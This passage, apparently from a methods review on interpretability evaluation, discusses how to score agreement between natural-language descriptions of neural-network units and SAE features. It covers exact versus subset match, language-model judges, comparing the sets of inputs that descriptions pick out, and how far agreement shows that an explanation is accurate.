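| Same | 81% | 99% |
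| Unrelated | 1% | 19% |

If 60% of pairs mean the same and the other 40% are unrelated, both scores should be 60%. This model would give an exact match of 49% and a subset match of 67%, a gap of 18 points, even though the sample contains no subsumption. Errors in the two directions are unlikely to be fully independent, so the real effect may be smaller. Still, a gap between the scores is evidence of subsumption only if the scorer rarely makes such errors.

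An entailment scorer will pass vague descriptions under the subset rule. For example, "This input shows various details" follows from almost any other description, so the scorer will treat it as very broad. The scorer needs a separate check for descriptions that don't rule anything out.

### Language-model judges

A general language model can follow written instructions, so in principle it can apply the same coding rule as a person. But researchers have mostly instructed models to apply a looser standard.

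Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to describe SAE features and used GPT-4.1-mini as a judge to compare these descriptions with Neuronpedia's. They asked the judge whether the description accurately describes when the feature activates, but gave it only the two descriptions. The judge answers on a five-point scale, with one example per point in the prompt, and its answer becomes a score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25.

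| Predicted description | Expected description | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| cooking recipes | financial transactions | 1 |
| dogs and cats | farm animals | 2 |
| sunny weather and rain | climate conditions | 3 |
| jazz musicians and concerts | music | 4 |
| Shakespeare's plays | works by Shakespeare | 5 |

The last example is a case of subsumption, because Shakespeare also wrote poems. Yet under the prompt's instructions, a 5 counts as a correct match, and the judge should choose 5 when unsure between 4 and 5. In the examples rated 3 and 4, the predicted description is also narrower than the expected one on a natural reading. These three pairs look alike under the subset rule but get different ratings, apparently according to how much the narrower description leaves out. That may be a sensible way to give partial credit, but no cutoff on this scale corresponds to either exact or subset match.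 None of the examples has a predicted description that is clearly broader than the expected one, so the judge has no example to follow when rating generic descriptions.

Averaging the ratings makes them even harder to interpret. The trained models that Li and colleagues tested on Llama features mostly scored between 70 and 77 out of 100. A score of 75 could mean that every description was slightly off, or that three quarters were perfect and the rest were unrelated to the reference. Copying the description of the most similar feature in the training data scored 58.5, so a description written for a different feature can score above 50.

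Other judges have simpler scales. Meng and colleagues used one that outputs only whether two descriptions agree. An earlier benchmark both graded descriptions directly and tested them on examples.

#### FIND: grading descriptions and matching examples

For *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) built artificial functions with known correct descriptions. Some of these functions imitate units that respond to one concept, such as road transport. When the researchers had GPT-4 directly grade how well descriptions agreed, it judged that "road transportation" and "transportation" described the same function. It also rated "maps countries to capitals" as highly similar to the same description with an exception for South America. A judge like this will count many pairs of descriptions as exact matches when one only covers the other. GPT-4 is an old model, so a current one may do better,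 but researchers would have to test that.

FIND's main method tests a description against examples instead of comparing it with another description. An evaluator model receives one description and three examples, one from the function being described and two from other functions, and has to pick the example that fits. On the functions that respond to concepts, the evaluator's scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with those of people doing the same task. Schwettmann and colleagues found this method more sensitive to small differences than direct grading, but note that vague descriptions can still score well.

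A description that is too broad loses little on this test because the wrong examples are usually easy to rule out. For a road-transport function described as "transportation", an evaluator choosing between "bus", "skiing" and "GPU" will pick "bus". The evaluator has trouble only if a wrong example is something like "airplane". FIND has 140 single concepts. If six of the others involve transport, two random wrong examples will include one of them about 8% of the time, and the evaluator would still guess right in about half of those cases. Leaving out "road" would lower the score by only about four percentage points. Drawing the wrong examples from related concepts would make the test much harder.

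#### How well judges agree with people

Two recent comparisons of language-model judges with people are encouraging, but neither tested whether a judge can tell a broader description from an equivalent one. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested language models on scoring the accuracy of answers. People agreed with one another with a chance-corrected score (Cohen's kappa) of 0.801, and the models that passed its test for human-like judging scored between 0.781 and 0.816. *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) had two experts rate 100 sets of five answers according to how the answers grouped by meaning. The language-model judge matched the experts' agreed rating exactly for 66% of the sets and was within one point for 91%.

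The check by Li and colleagues is closer to the task because it used real feature descriptions. In each of 100 comparisons, one person read two predicted descriptions and their references, then decided which prediction was better or whether they were equally good. The judge's ratings led to the same choice in 64 comparisons and the opposite preference in only three. The 81.25% agreement that the paper cites includes partial credit for near misses.

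Li and colleagues chose this design because a person and a model may start from different baselines. But the check therefore can't detect a judge that is consistently too generous. If the judge rated every narrower description as a perfect match, its preferences might still mostly agree with the person's. The researchers also examined 100 outputs that the judge had given the lowest rating and found that it had wrongly rejected 11% of them, typically over slight differences in wording. They report no similar check of the highest ratings, where a judge that ignores subsumption would make most of its mistakes.

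A judge can also have high overall agreement with people and still miss the cases that matter. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) compared language models with people on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is supposed to be more acceptable than the other. The models agreed with the majority of human judges on 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more than a panel of five people did. But the models found only 9% to 20% of the problem pairs that the validation was meant to catch, while a single person found 47%. Problem pairs made up only 5.5% of the collection, so missing most of them barely affected overall agreement. Similarly, if only 2% of description pairs fail subset match, as in the bird study, a judge that passes every pair is right 98% of the time.

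#### A more useful prompt

A judge needs to return a relation if its answers are to give both scores. The following prompt adapts the rule for human judges.

> Each description applies to some marked image regions and not to others. Is there an ordinary region that fits A but not B? Is there one that fits B but not A? Is there one that fits both? Give an example for each "yes". If either description is too vague to decide, answer "unclear".

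A program can turn the model's answers into codes, so the model doesn't have to set how much credit a broader description gets. The precautions for human judges, such as hiding the source of each description, apply here too. A person can use the model's examples to check unexpected answers, although a model can produce a plausible example for a wrong answer.

Each pair should go through the judge twice, with the order reversed the second time. If A is judged wider in the first run, it should be judged wider in the second. If the answer changes, at least one of the two is wrong, so this check can find errors without human labels. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* gives reason to expect such errors. It tested how well models' internal states distinguish broader from narrower words. Reversing the order of the words and changing the label to match lowered accuracy on broader words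 by 0.07 to 0.09, and the paper concludes that the models don't represent the two directions evenly.

### A test set for any scorer

The most direct way to find out what a scorer measures is to test it on pairs of descriptions whose relation is already known. Each reference description needs six partners, as in this example for a language-model feature.

| Relation to "names of rivers" | Partner | Exact match | Subset match |
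|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "what rivers are called" | yes | yes |
| Broader | "place names" | no | yes |
| Narrower | "names of African rivers" | no | yes |
| Co-hyponym | "names of mountains" | no | no |
| Unrelated | "cooking instructions" | no | no |
| Vacuous | "certain words in context" | no | no |

The references should come from the study in which the scorer will be used, because a scorer that handles bird parts may fail on legal phrases. People should write, or at least check, the descriptions paired with them. If the same language model writes the pairs and judges them, it may make the same mistake both times. WordNet can supply broader, narrower and co-hyponym nouns in bulk, but a scorer based on WordNet would then do well because the test pairs came from the same source.

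The test set should include some pairs where shared words are a poor guide to meaning. "River banks" and "investment banks" share a word but describe different things, while "long, thin objects" covers "brown snakes" though they have no words in common. People who write several versions of the judge's prompt should use one half of the test set to choose between them and report results on the other half.

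The results should show how the scorer coded each relation. The table below is an invented example with 100 pairs per row, where "wider" and "narrower" describe the partner.

| True relation | Coded same | Coded wider | Coded narrower | Coded no match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 94 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Broader | 45 | 48 | 4 | 3 |
| Narrower | 30 | 8 | 59 | 3 |
| Co-hyponym | 6 | 2 | 2 | 90 |
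| Unrelated | 0 | 1 | 0 | 99 |
| Vacuous | 0 | 70 | 0 | 30 |

This scorer is right on about 85% of the 600 pairs under either rule, but its two scores are not necessarily equally trustworthy, because their errors have very different causes. Most errors under the exact rule come from treating broader and narrower descriptions as paraphrases, while those under the subset rule come mainly from passing vacuous descriptions.

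The table also allows a rough estimate of how the scorer would distort a real study. The bird study found 57% equivalent names, 41% subsumption and 2% neither. If broader and narrower names were equally common and the 2% were like co-hyponyms, this scorer would report an exact match of about 69%, which is 12 points too high. It would report a subset match of about 96%, which is nearly right because so few names were incompatible or vague.

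If each pair goes through the scorer in both orders, the share of pairs that got inconsistent answers belongs in a separate column.

Cosine and BERTScore return a number instead of a code, so the table should show their range of scores for each relation. If co-hyponyms score about as high as broader and narrower pairs, no threshold can reproduce subset match. If the scores of paraphrases also overlap with these, the measure can't reproduce exact match either, and researchers should report it only as similarity.

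## Comparing descriptions by the inputs they pick out

The scorers described so far compare only words, so they have to guess which inputs each description applies to. A more direct method is to apply both descriptions to the same inputs and compare the sets of inputs they fit. Labellers then answer many easy questions, such as whether a given picture shows a dog, instead of one hard question, such as whether "canine" means the same as "dog". The bird-classifier study also compared sets when it matched groups by the heat maps they shared, but its annotators formed those groups by sorting and never applied each other's names.

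### From two descriptions to two sets

1. Choose a collection of inputs and decide what counts as one input.
2. Have a person or a language model mark which inputs fit description A.
3. Have a different person, or the same model in a separate query, mark which inputs fit description B without seeing A.
4. Count the inputs that fit A, the inputs that fit B and the inputs that fit both.

Labellers who see "dog" next to "animal" will probably mark every dog as an animal on principle, which only repeats the comparison of words. They shouldn't see the unit's activations either. The counts then give

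share of A inside B = (inputs in both) / (inputs in A)

share of B inside A = (inputs in both) / (inputs in B)

Jaccard index = (inputs in both) / (inputs in at least one)

This is the same Jaccard index that MASI uses, but it counts inputs instead of list items, so it doesn't require a list of all the parts of a bird.

Suppose the collection has 1,000 photographs. "Dog" fits 100 of them, "animal" fits 300 and "canine" fits 104.

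| Pair | Fit both | Share of "dog" inside the other | Share of the other inside "dog" | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" and "animal" | 98 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| "dog" and "canine" | 95 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

Nearly all the dogs are animals but only a third of the animals are dogs, so "animal" covers "dog". Both shares are high for "dog" and "canine", so those two are close to equivalent. You can't tell from the Jaccard index alone which description is wider, or whether either covers the other. Two sets of 100 with 49 members in common would also score 0.32, and neither covers the other.

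Real labels rarely give perfect containment. Here two photographs count as dogs but not as animals, perhaps because they show toy dogs and the labellers treated them differently. A yes-or-no score therefore needs a cutoff. Zhang and colleagues treat one set as lying inside another if at least 70% of its members do. By this rule, "dog" and "canine" are equivalent and "animal" is wider than "dog". A cutoff of 95% would be too strict here, because it would make "canine" wider than "dog". But 70% can be too loose, since a description that fits 100 inputs would count as equivalent to one that fits only 75 of them. Researchers should fix the cutoff in advance and report the share of each set that lies inside the other.

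The same labels also show how well each description fits a unit. Suppose a unit fires on 110 of the photographs, and 96 of those fit "dog" while 108 fit "animal". The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision *P* and recall *R*, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is high only if both are high.

| Description | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| animal | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.53 |

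"Dog" and "animal" pass subset match, but anyone who relied on "animal" would expect the unit to fire on 192 photographs where it doesn't.

Labelling 1,000 inputs takes far more work than judging one pair of phrases. However, a description's labels can be reused in every comparison that involves it, so five rounds of labelling are enough for all ten pairs from five describers.

### Choosing the inputs

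Many descriptions fit very few inputs. If a description fits one input in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 inputs will contain no examples of it about 90% of the time. The fraction of its inputs that another description also fits is then undefined, because it is zero divided by zero.

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a later study from the same group as *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, addresses this problem for image neurons. It measures how closely a description tracks a neuron's activation across a whole dataset. Having three people label every image would have cost about $600 per description, so the researchers used importance sampling. They first used a cheap model that relates images to text to estimate which images fit the description. They then drew most of their sample from images that seemed to fit and also activated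 the neuron strongly, and weighted each image to correct for its chance of selection. This needed about 30 times fewer labels than random sampling for the same accuracy.

A comparison of two descriptions can use the same idea. Suppose a small model flags 400 of 1,000 images as possibly fitting either description. Labellers could check all 400 and a random 60 of the other 600, counting each of those 60 ten times. The estimates stay unbiased even if the model missed some images, but they become noisier because each missed match among the 60 adds ten to the count.

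#### Why top-activating inputs hide overbreadth

The unit's top-activating inputs are convenient because the describers have usually seen them already, but they can fail to distinguish a broad description from a narrow one. If the top 50 photographs all show dogs, then "dog", "canine" and "animal" each fit all 50, and every share and every Jaccard index is 1. Oikarinen and colleagues make a related criticism of earlier studies, which asked people whether a description matched the top images and so measured only recall.

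Samples with equal numbers of firing and non-firing inputs have a milder version of the same fault. In the invented example, such a sample would contain the 110 photographs on which the unit fires and 110 random ones from the other 890. "Animal" fits 108 of the first group and about 24 of the second, so its F1 rises from 0.53 to 0.89, close to the 0.93 for "dog". If the 96 dogs that activate the unit all count as animals, the share of "animal" photographs that also fit "dog" rises from 0.33 to 0.73. At a 70% cutoff, the two descriptions would now count as equivalent. Counting each non-firing photograph about eight times removes the distortion, because it restores the proportion of non-firing photographs in the full collection.

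#### Near misses

Random inputs also contain few near misses, so Hoang and colleagues test descriptions against co-hyponyms, which are concepts in the same category, such as two breeds of dog. In their example, a neuron responds to golden retrievers but is mistakenly described as "pembroke", a breed of corgi. The neuron probably responds more to a pembroke than to a cat or a horse, so a test against animals other than dogs would support the wrong description almost as strongly as the right one.

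Near misses are just as useful for comparing two descriptions. Pictures of other breeds will separate "dog" from "golden retriever" even if every dog in the original sample was a golden retriever. If an image generator supplies these pictures, people or a model still need to label them, because generated images don't always match their prompts.

Adding near misses changes the sample's proportions and therefore the scores. If 60 of the 100 dog pictures in a sample show golden retrievers, the Jaccard index for "dog" and "golden retriever" is 0.6. Adding 200 pictures of other breeds lowers it to 0.2, although neither description's meaning has changed. Results for near misses should therefore stay separate from results for ordinary inputs.

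### How consistently people and models apply a description

Comparing sets works only if labellers can apply the descriptions reliably. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this with crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Even for clear concepts such as "lizard", the workers' answers differed from the dataset's labels about 13% of the time. In a later version of the study, they also reported Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement among several raters, corrected for chance.

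| Raters | What they applied | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | clear image categories | 0.395 |
| Online workers | automatic descriptions of neurons in ResNet-50 | 0.274 |
| Online workers | automatic descriptions of neurons in a vision transformer | 0.191 |
| Three of the researchers | clear image categories | 0.774 |

The workers' low agreement is probably partly due to rushing, since they spent about 15 seconds on a task of 15 images. The researchers did much better on the same kind of category, so careful people can apply a clear description fairly consistently. Some disagreement also comes from the descriptions. For example, one automatic method sometimes produced "Undetermined Selectivity", which nobody can apply to a picture.

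An error rate of 13% would make comparing the sets almost useless. The table below shows the Jaccard index to expect when two groups of raters apply *the same* description to 1,000 inputs. It assumes that each rater is wrong on 13% of inputs, independently of the others, and that each group decides by majority vote.

| Raters per input in each set | Description fits 100 inputs | Description fits 10 inputs |
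|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.63 |

If a single rater judged each description, two sets of ratings for "dog" would agree less than "dog" and "animal" did in the invented example. The problem is worst for descriptions that fit few inputs. If a description fits ten of 1,000 inputs, a single rater would correctly accept about nine of those ten but wrongly accept about 129 of the other 990. Real raters probably make fewer mistakes on obviously unrelated pictures, so these figures are likely too pessimistic.

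Oikarinen and colleagues reduce the problem by accounting for how rare a concept is. In one version of their method, every image starts with a 1% probability of fitting the description. If raters are wrong 13% of the time, one "yes" raises that probability to only 6%, while three out of three raise it to 75%. Another version starts from the cheap model's guesses. Together, the two versions reduced the number of ratings needed by a factor of about five.

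Any study that compares sets should have two labellers apply the same description, to measure the highest agreement it can expect. A Jaccard index of 0.87 for "dog" and "canine" means near-equivalence if "dog" scores 0.9 against itself, but probably reflects a real difference, even if a small one, if "dog" scores 0.99.

#### Keeping only descriptions that others can apply

Researchers can also discard descriptions that labellers apply inconsistently. Wang, Xu and Yang (2026) do this for features that help to classify texts in *Interpretable Discriminative Text Representations via Agreement and Label Disentanglement*. Two language models independently label the texts using a feature's written definition, and the researchers keep the feature only if Cohen's kappa between the two sets of labels is at least 0.70. They say that abstract definitions, such as whether the tone is ironic, tend to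 fail on borderline texts, while more concrete ones pass.

Wang and colleagues then checked the remaining features with 232 human raters. The raters agreed more with each other, and with the models, on these features than on concepts from a comparison method without the screen. This suggests that the screen selects definitions that are easier to apply.

A kappa of 0.70 is still a fairly low bar for comparing sets. If two labellers each apply a description to 100 of 1,000 inputs, a kappa of 0.70 means their sets share only 73 inputs, a Jaccard index of 0.57. If a description barely passes, labellers apply it too inconsistently for a comparison to show that it means the same as another description.

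Agreement between models can also overstate how clear a definition is. On semantic features for one news-classification task, kappa between models was about 0.36 higher than kappa between people. Human carelessness could explain some of that difference, but Wang and colleagues warn that models with overlapping training data may share blind spots. A model that misreads two descriptions in the same way will make their input sets look more alike than they are. Having people label a few hundred of the same inputs would help detect such errors.

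### Turning descriptions back into sets of tokens

Zhang and colleagues tested how much of a unit's behaviour can be put into words. Their units were SAE features of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, and their inputs were 168,964 tokens, the words and word fragments that the model reads. For each set of tokens to be described, they showed Claude Haiku 5.5, another language model, 30 tokens from the set and 30 from outside it. The outside tokens were similar in length, frequency and whether they were English words, so Claude could not use those properties to tell the two groups apart. Claude wrote a rule of at most 20 words or answered that it saw no clear pattern. In a separate query, it was given only the rule and picked which new tokens satisfied it.

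Claude wrote a rule for 79% of a random sample of units, but only 26% of the units had a rule that passed the test on new tokens. A rule passed if the share of firing tokens it accepted and the share of other tokens it rejected averaged at least 0.75. Zhang and colleagues say a rule usually describes only the core of what a unit responds to.

#### The sample changed which description looked best

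For the unit chosen to represent the letter "b", a rule scored 0.93 on the held-out tokens but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The held-out sample favoured broad rules because it contained fixed numbers of tokens from each group rather than matching the groups' true proportions.

The choice of tokens also produced most of the apparent advantage of the broadest description, "contains the letter". Zhang and colleagues tried several descriptions on units that fired on nearly all of a letter's tokens plus many others. On a sample with equal groups, "contains the letter" scored 0.78, Claude's rules 0.73 and "starts with the letter" 0.56. On the whole vocabulary, every description they tried scored between 0.55 and 0.65.

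#### Returning to the original unit

The researchers also made round trips, in which they took all the tokens that a rule accepted, searched for the unit that best matched them, and checked whether it was the unit that the rule described. For the letter units, they recovered the described unit in 26% of cases when they chose the smallest unit that fired on at least 70% of the accepted tokens, and in 66% when they chose the unit with the highest F1. Researchers who report round trips therefore have to state how they chose the unit.

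For narrower sets, round trips could lead to much broader units. Zhang and colleagues had Claude write a rule describing the tokens on which two particular units both fired. These sets had a median of 110 tokens, but the units that the search returned fired on a median of 9,798, and on average only 19% of those tokens satisfied the rule. For example, a rule about farming terms led to a unit for everyday nouns in German, French, Spanish and Portuguese.

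#### Testing whether one unit's description covers another's

The experiment closest to subset match used pairs of units in which one unit, the wider, fired on at least 70% of the other's tokens. Claude wrote a rule for each unit. A pair passed if the wider unit's rule accepted the narrower unit's tokens and the narrower unit's rule rejected the wider unit's remaining tokens.

| Share of all tokens on which the wider unit fires | Pairs | Passed |
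|---|---|---|
| under 1% | 40 | 70% |
| 1% to 10% | 37 | 32% |
| over 10% | 37 | 3% |

Units for Reuters and CNN, for instance, fell under a unit for news media. No pair passed when the researchers replaced the wider unit with another of the same size. But 87% of the narrower units that fell under a wider one fell under a very wide one, so most of the containment between units did not reflect one being a kind of the other.

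Descriptions can also overlap by chance. In the invented example, 30% of the photographs show animals, so about 30% of the inputs that fit an unrelated description would also fit "animal". If a description fits 80% of all inputs, almost any other description would pass a 70% cutoff for falling inside it. The correction for chance used for exact and subset match also works here. It changes the share of "dog" inside "animal" from 0.98 to (0.98 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or 0.97, so the size of "animal" doesn't explain the overlap. A description that fits every input gets no credit, because the share expected by chance is already 1.

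The 70% pass rate for specific units also calls for some caution. In that group, the wider unit's rule matched 81% of the narrower unit's tokens on average but only 35% of the wider unit's other tokens, so the rule for "news media" might fit CNN well but miss much of what else activates the unit. Zhang and colleagues also note that Claude over-generalises from the most noticeable tokens, and that isolated tokens reveal only features tied to particular words or spellings. Descriptions of features that depend on a whole passage might score higher or lower.

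### When wording and inputs disagree

In *Explaining Datasets in Words*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024) sort texts into clusters, each defined by a phrase such as "has a topic of sports". A language model decides whether each text fits the phrase. To test the method, they ran it on collections with known topics and compared each known topic with the learned phrase whose texts matched it best. They scored the similarity of the wording and, separately, the F1 between the two sets of texts, which shows how much the two scores can differ.

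The table gives four of their results for DBPedia, a collection of short encyclopedia entries. The last two columns are estimates calculated from the published F1 scores and set sizes, which are rounded.

| Known topic | Learned description | Wording score | F1 | Share of topic inside description | Share of description inside topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| athlete | sports | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
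| building | historical buildings | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| animal | a specific species of plant or animal | 0.50 | 0.65 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| artist | music | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The wording score is the same in every row, but the sets range from nearly identical to barely overlapping. The species description covers "animal" because it is a list with an extra item. "Artist" and "music" only overlap, presumably because some artists are painters and some music entries are about albums. Comparing "film" with "film" gave an F1 of 0.91, so even identical words did not give identical sets. The known topics probably came from DBPedia's categories, which may not match what the language model classifies as a film.

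The first two rows also show the main weakness of comparing sets, which is that the result depends on the sample. Sports include matches and stadiums as well as athletes, but nearly all the sports entries in this sample were apparently about athletes. "Historical buildings" is narrower than "building", yet the two picked out almost the same entries. Someone judging only the wording would probably code that pair as subsumption, while comparing the sets makes it look like equivalence. The two descriptions are interchangeable for sorting these entries, but they would pick out different entries in a collection with many new office blocks.

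A larger sample from the same source would not help much, because it would contain the same kinds of buildings. Researchers need inputs that should fit one description but not the other. Judges who follow the written coding rule already name such inputs when they say that something fits A but not B, and researchers can search for real examples or write some.

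## What an agreement score says about whether an explanation is right

Two descriptions can match in their wording and in the inputs they pick out, and both can still be wrong about the unit. How much agreement shows about accuracy depends on how strict the score is and where the reference description came from. In SAEVerbalizer, Meng and colleagues trained a language model to describe SAE features. It is a useful case because they checked a sample of possible references by hand and published the judge's full instructions.

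### What counts as agreement for SAEVerbalizer

The score is the percentage of test features for which a language-model judge rates the generated description as agreeing with Neuronpedia's. Two descriptions count as agreeing if they are synonyms, overlap strongly, or have a strong direct association, or if one is a subset of the other. The judge should reject a pair only if the descriptions are "meaningfully unrelated".

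This is looser than subset match. "Doctors" and "hospitals" fail subset match because they apply to different things, but this judge would probably accept them as closely associated.

The table gives the scores for the best configuration, for the same model before training, and for a version trained and tested with a much weaker signal from the feature.

| Test set | Features | Untrained model | Best configuration | Signal at 1/20 of normal strength |
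|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole SAE, standard filter | 1,000 | 1.6% | 52.3% | 18.9% |
| Start of the SAE's list, strict filter | 200 | 2.5% | 80.5% | 44.5% |
| Whole SAE, strict filter | 1,000 | 1.2% | 56.1% | 16.2% |

Meng and colleagues don't report how many of the accepted pairs were synonyms, subsets or only associated, so we can't calculate the exact-match or subset-match rate from these figures. If the judge followed its instructions, neither rate can be higher than the scores in the table. The failures are easier to interpret. On the first test set, nearly half of the outputs had no meaningful connection to the reference, even by this generous standard.

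The untrained model's low scores show that the judge doesn't accept just anything. But they are a poor estimate of chance agreement, because an untrained model may not write anything that resembles a Neuronpedia description. Shuffling the trained model's outputs among the features would give a better estimate. The weak-signal scores give a rough idea of how high chance agreement could be. Some of the 44.5% must come from the little signal that remained, but some may come from phrases general enough to suit many features. If chance agreement on that set were as high as 44.5%, the corrected score would be 0.65, compared with 0.80 when the untrained model is the baseline.

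### Checking the references

Before choosing their references, Meng and colleagues inspected 200 randomly chosen features and their Neuronpedia descriptions.

| Result | Features | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples showed no coherent pattern | 155 | 77.5% |
| Coherent pattern, inaccurate description | 22 | 11% |
| Coherent pattern, accurate description | 23 | 11.5% |

Even when a feature had a clear pattern, its description was right only about half the time. Given the sample size, the true share of features with both a coherent pattern and an accurate description could plausibly be from 8% to 17%. These features came from layer 31, but the best agreement scores came from layer 16, where the proportions may differ.

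The researchers responded by filtering the references with another language model, in two stages.

1. The model looked at up to 12 top-activating excerpts per feature. It decided whether the description matched each one, then rated the consistency of the excerpts and the specificity of the description from 1 to 5. A feature stayed in if at least 75% of the excerpts matched and both ratings were 3 or higher.
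2. The model repeated the assessment more strictly with up to eight excerpts. The standard filter required matches on at least 87.5% of them and ratings of 4 or higher. The strict filter required both ratings to be 5.

The filter had to work very well because so few of the original descriptions were good. Suppose that 115 of 1,000 features have a coherent pattern and an accurate description. If the filter keeps 60% of those and 5% of the other 885, it keeps 69 good references and 44 bad ones. If it keeps only 1% of the other 885, the number of bad references falls to nine. Meng and colleagues checked 50 of the retained pairs and found them generally sound, but they don't say how many were correct. Even if all 50 were, the error rate among all the retained pairs could be nearly 6%.

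The filter is also limited to text on which the feature fires strongly. The specificity rating discourages vague descriptions, but the procedure doesn't test whether the feature stays inactive on other inputs that fit the description.

Qwen3-30B both filtered the references and judged agreement. This doesn't make the score circular, because the filter compares a text with examples, while the judge compares two texts. But if Qwen3 misinterprets a technical term, it could accept a wrong reference and then count a generated description with the same error as agreeing. Filtering also removes most of the features that are hard to describe, so the scores are weak evidence about the SAE as a whole.

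Meng and colleagues argue that filtering makes agreement a reasonable proxy for quality at scale, though not proof of correctness.

### When the reference is the worse description

The "forever" feature is one of several examples in which SAEVerbalizer's description differs from Neuronpedia's in focus or level of detail.

| Neuronpedia | SAEVerbalizer | Most strongly activating word |
|---|---|---|
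| lasting, enduring, eternal states | forever | "forever" |
| describing bad or unpleasant things | nasty | "nasty" |
| energetic social activities and atmospheres | lively atmosphere | "lively" |
| utmost care, respect, or seriousness | utmost importance | "utmost" |

For the first two features, the narrower description fits the evidence better. The description "forever" would fail exact match, even though the error is apparently in the reference. Subset match would accept the pair, which is fairer to SAEVerbalizer, but it would also accept it if "forever" were the reference and the new description were the long, vague one.

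The narrower description isn't always better. "Lively" activates its feature in texts about debates and music as well as atmospheres, so "lively atmosphere" is probably too narrow. For "utmost", neither description covers the other, because "importance" is missing from Neuronpedia's list. The best description is probably just the word "utmost".

The researchers selected these cases, and the evidence comes from the strongest activations, so some of the broader descriptions may be more accurate than they look.

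### How agreement and accuracy come apart

#### A wrong reference

An accurate description should not match a wrong reference. In the audit, 23 of the 45 coherent features had accurate Neuronpedia descriptions. If those 45 descriptions were the references, a describer who was right about every feature would score about 51% on exact match, while one who copied Neuronpedia word for word would score 100%.

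A subset match can hide a wrong reference description. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that responds to the word "Hates" in film titles, which an existing method had described as "third-person singular verbs". Texts written to fit that description did not activate the feature. But "hates" is a third-person singular verb, so the wrong description covers the right one and the pair passes as a subset match. Another feature responded to the programming language Dart, but Neuronpedia's description was about web development instructions, and texts written from it did not activate the feature. The paper uses these examples to show the advantages of its own method, so they don't indicate how common such errors are.

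#### The same mistake twice

If two describers work independently, agreement is good evidence that they are right, because they are unlikely to make the same mistake. But they often see the same top-activating inputs. If those inputs all show golden retrievers, both describers may say the unit responds to golden retrievers even if it responds to every dog.

A higher agreement score can be weaker evidence that the shared descriptions are right. Suppose two describers are each right about half the units. If their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over 20 wrong descriptions per unit, they agree on about 26% of the units, and 95% of the descriptions they agree on are right. Now suppose they are right about the same half, and misleading examples lead them to the same wrong description for another 40%. They agree on 90% of the units, but only 56% of those shared descriptions are right.

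Correcting for chance with shuffled pairs doesn't remove agreement caused by a shared mistake, because the mistake is specific to the unit. Giving the describers different examples from the unit's whole activation range would work better. SAEVerbalizer takes no examples as input, but Meng and colleagues warn that it may have learned such mistakes from its training descriptions.

#### Descriptions that are too broad

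Many automatic descriptions are too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". The description "the name Tom" would have perfect recall but poor precision, because the feature doesn't fire on most mentions of Tom. In an informal check, the researchers had language models turn descriptions of some features into search patterns and compared the matches with the features' activations. About half of the descriptions were almost perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

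Subset match can't detect this bias. "First names" covers "the name Tom", which covers "Tom after Hello", so any two of these descriptions would pass. Exact match detects the bias only if the two descriptions differ in breadth.

#### Units with several meanings

If a unit responds to several unrelated things, two describers can name different ones and both be partly right, like "dog" and "cat" for a unit that fires on pets. If a unit has five equally common triggers and each describer names one at random, they will agree 20% of the time. If it has two triggers that account for 70% and 30% of its activations, and each describer names them with those probabilities, they will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

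In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) look for such triggers by having GPT-4o write several descriptions of a neuron from its top examples, splitting them into single conditions and grouping similar ones. They found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 groups per neuron in the Llama-3.1-8B layers they studied, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. They studied the 200 neurons in each layer that activated most often, and these may have more triggers than others.

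Descriptions of a neuron can disagree even when the same model writes them. GPT-4o first described one Llama neuron as responding to calculations, then to the beginnings of comments or lines of code, and then to incomplete or faulty code. "Calculations" and "beginnings of comments" would fail both exact and subset match. Several of the six descriptions in NeuronScope's final list for this neuron concern comments or the "#" symbol, but none mentions calculations. Calculations could be a real trigger that was lost in the grouping, or GPT-4o could have been wrong about them.

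The number of groups can also overstate the number of meanings. For a neuron that responds to place names, NeuronScope lists the following:

- the word "Rolla" (a town in Missouri)
- towns known for particular institutions, events or characteristics
- any populated place in the world

These three descriptions look more like one meaning at three levels of detail than three different meanings. Each would pass subset match against the others, but only the widest predicts that the neuron will fire on the name of an obscure village.

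Accuracy tests can also miss a rare trigger. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the invented example of a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles. If no test text mentions Los Angeles, "Socrates" will look like a complete description. Two describers who had seen only the Socrates examples would agree perfectly.

#### One description for many units

A description can be accurate without identifying the unit, because it may also fit other units. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined expert-written labels for 722 SAE features from two language models. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of them shared a label with at least one other feature. Experts labeled 101 of the features "plural nouns."

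McCann measures how much a label narrows down the choice of feature in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates:

information = log₂ *N* − Σ (*n*_a/*N*) log₂ *n*_a

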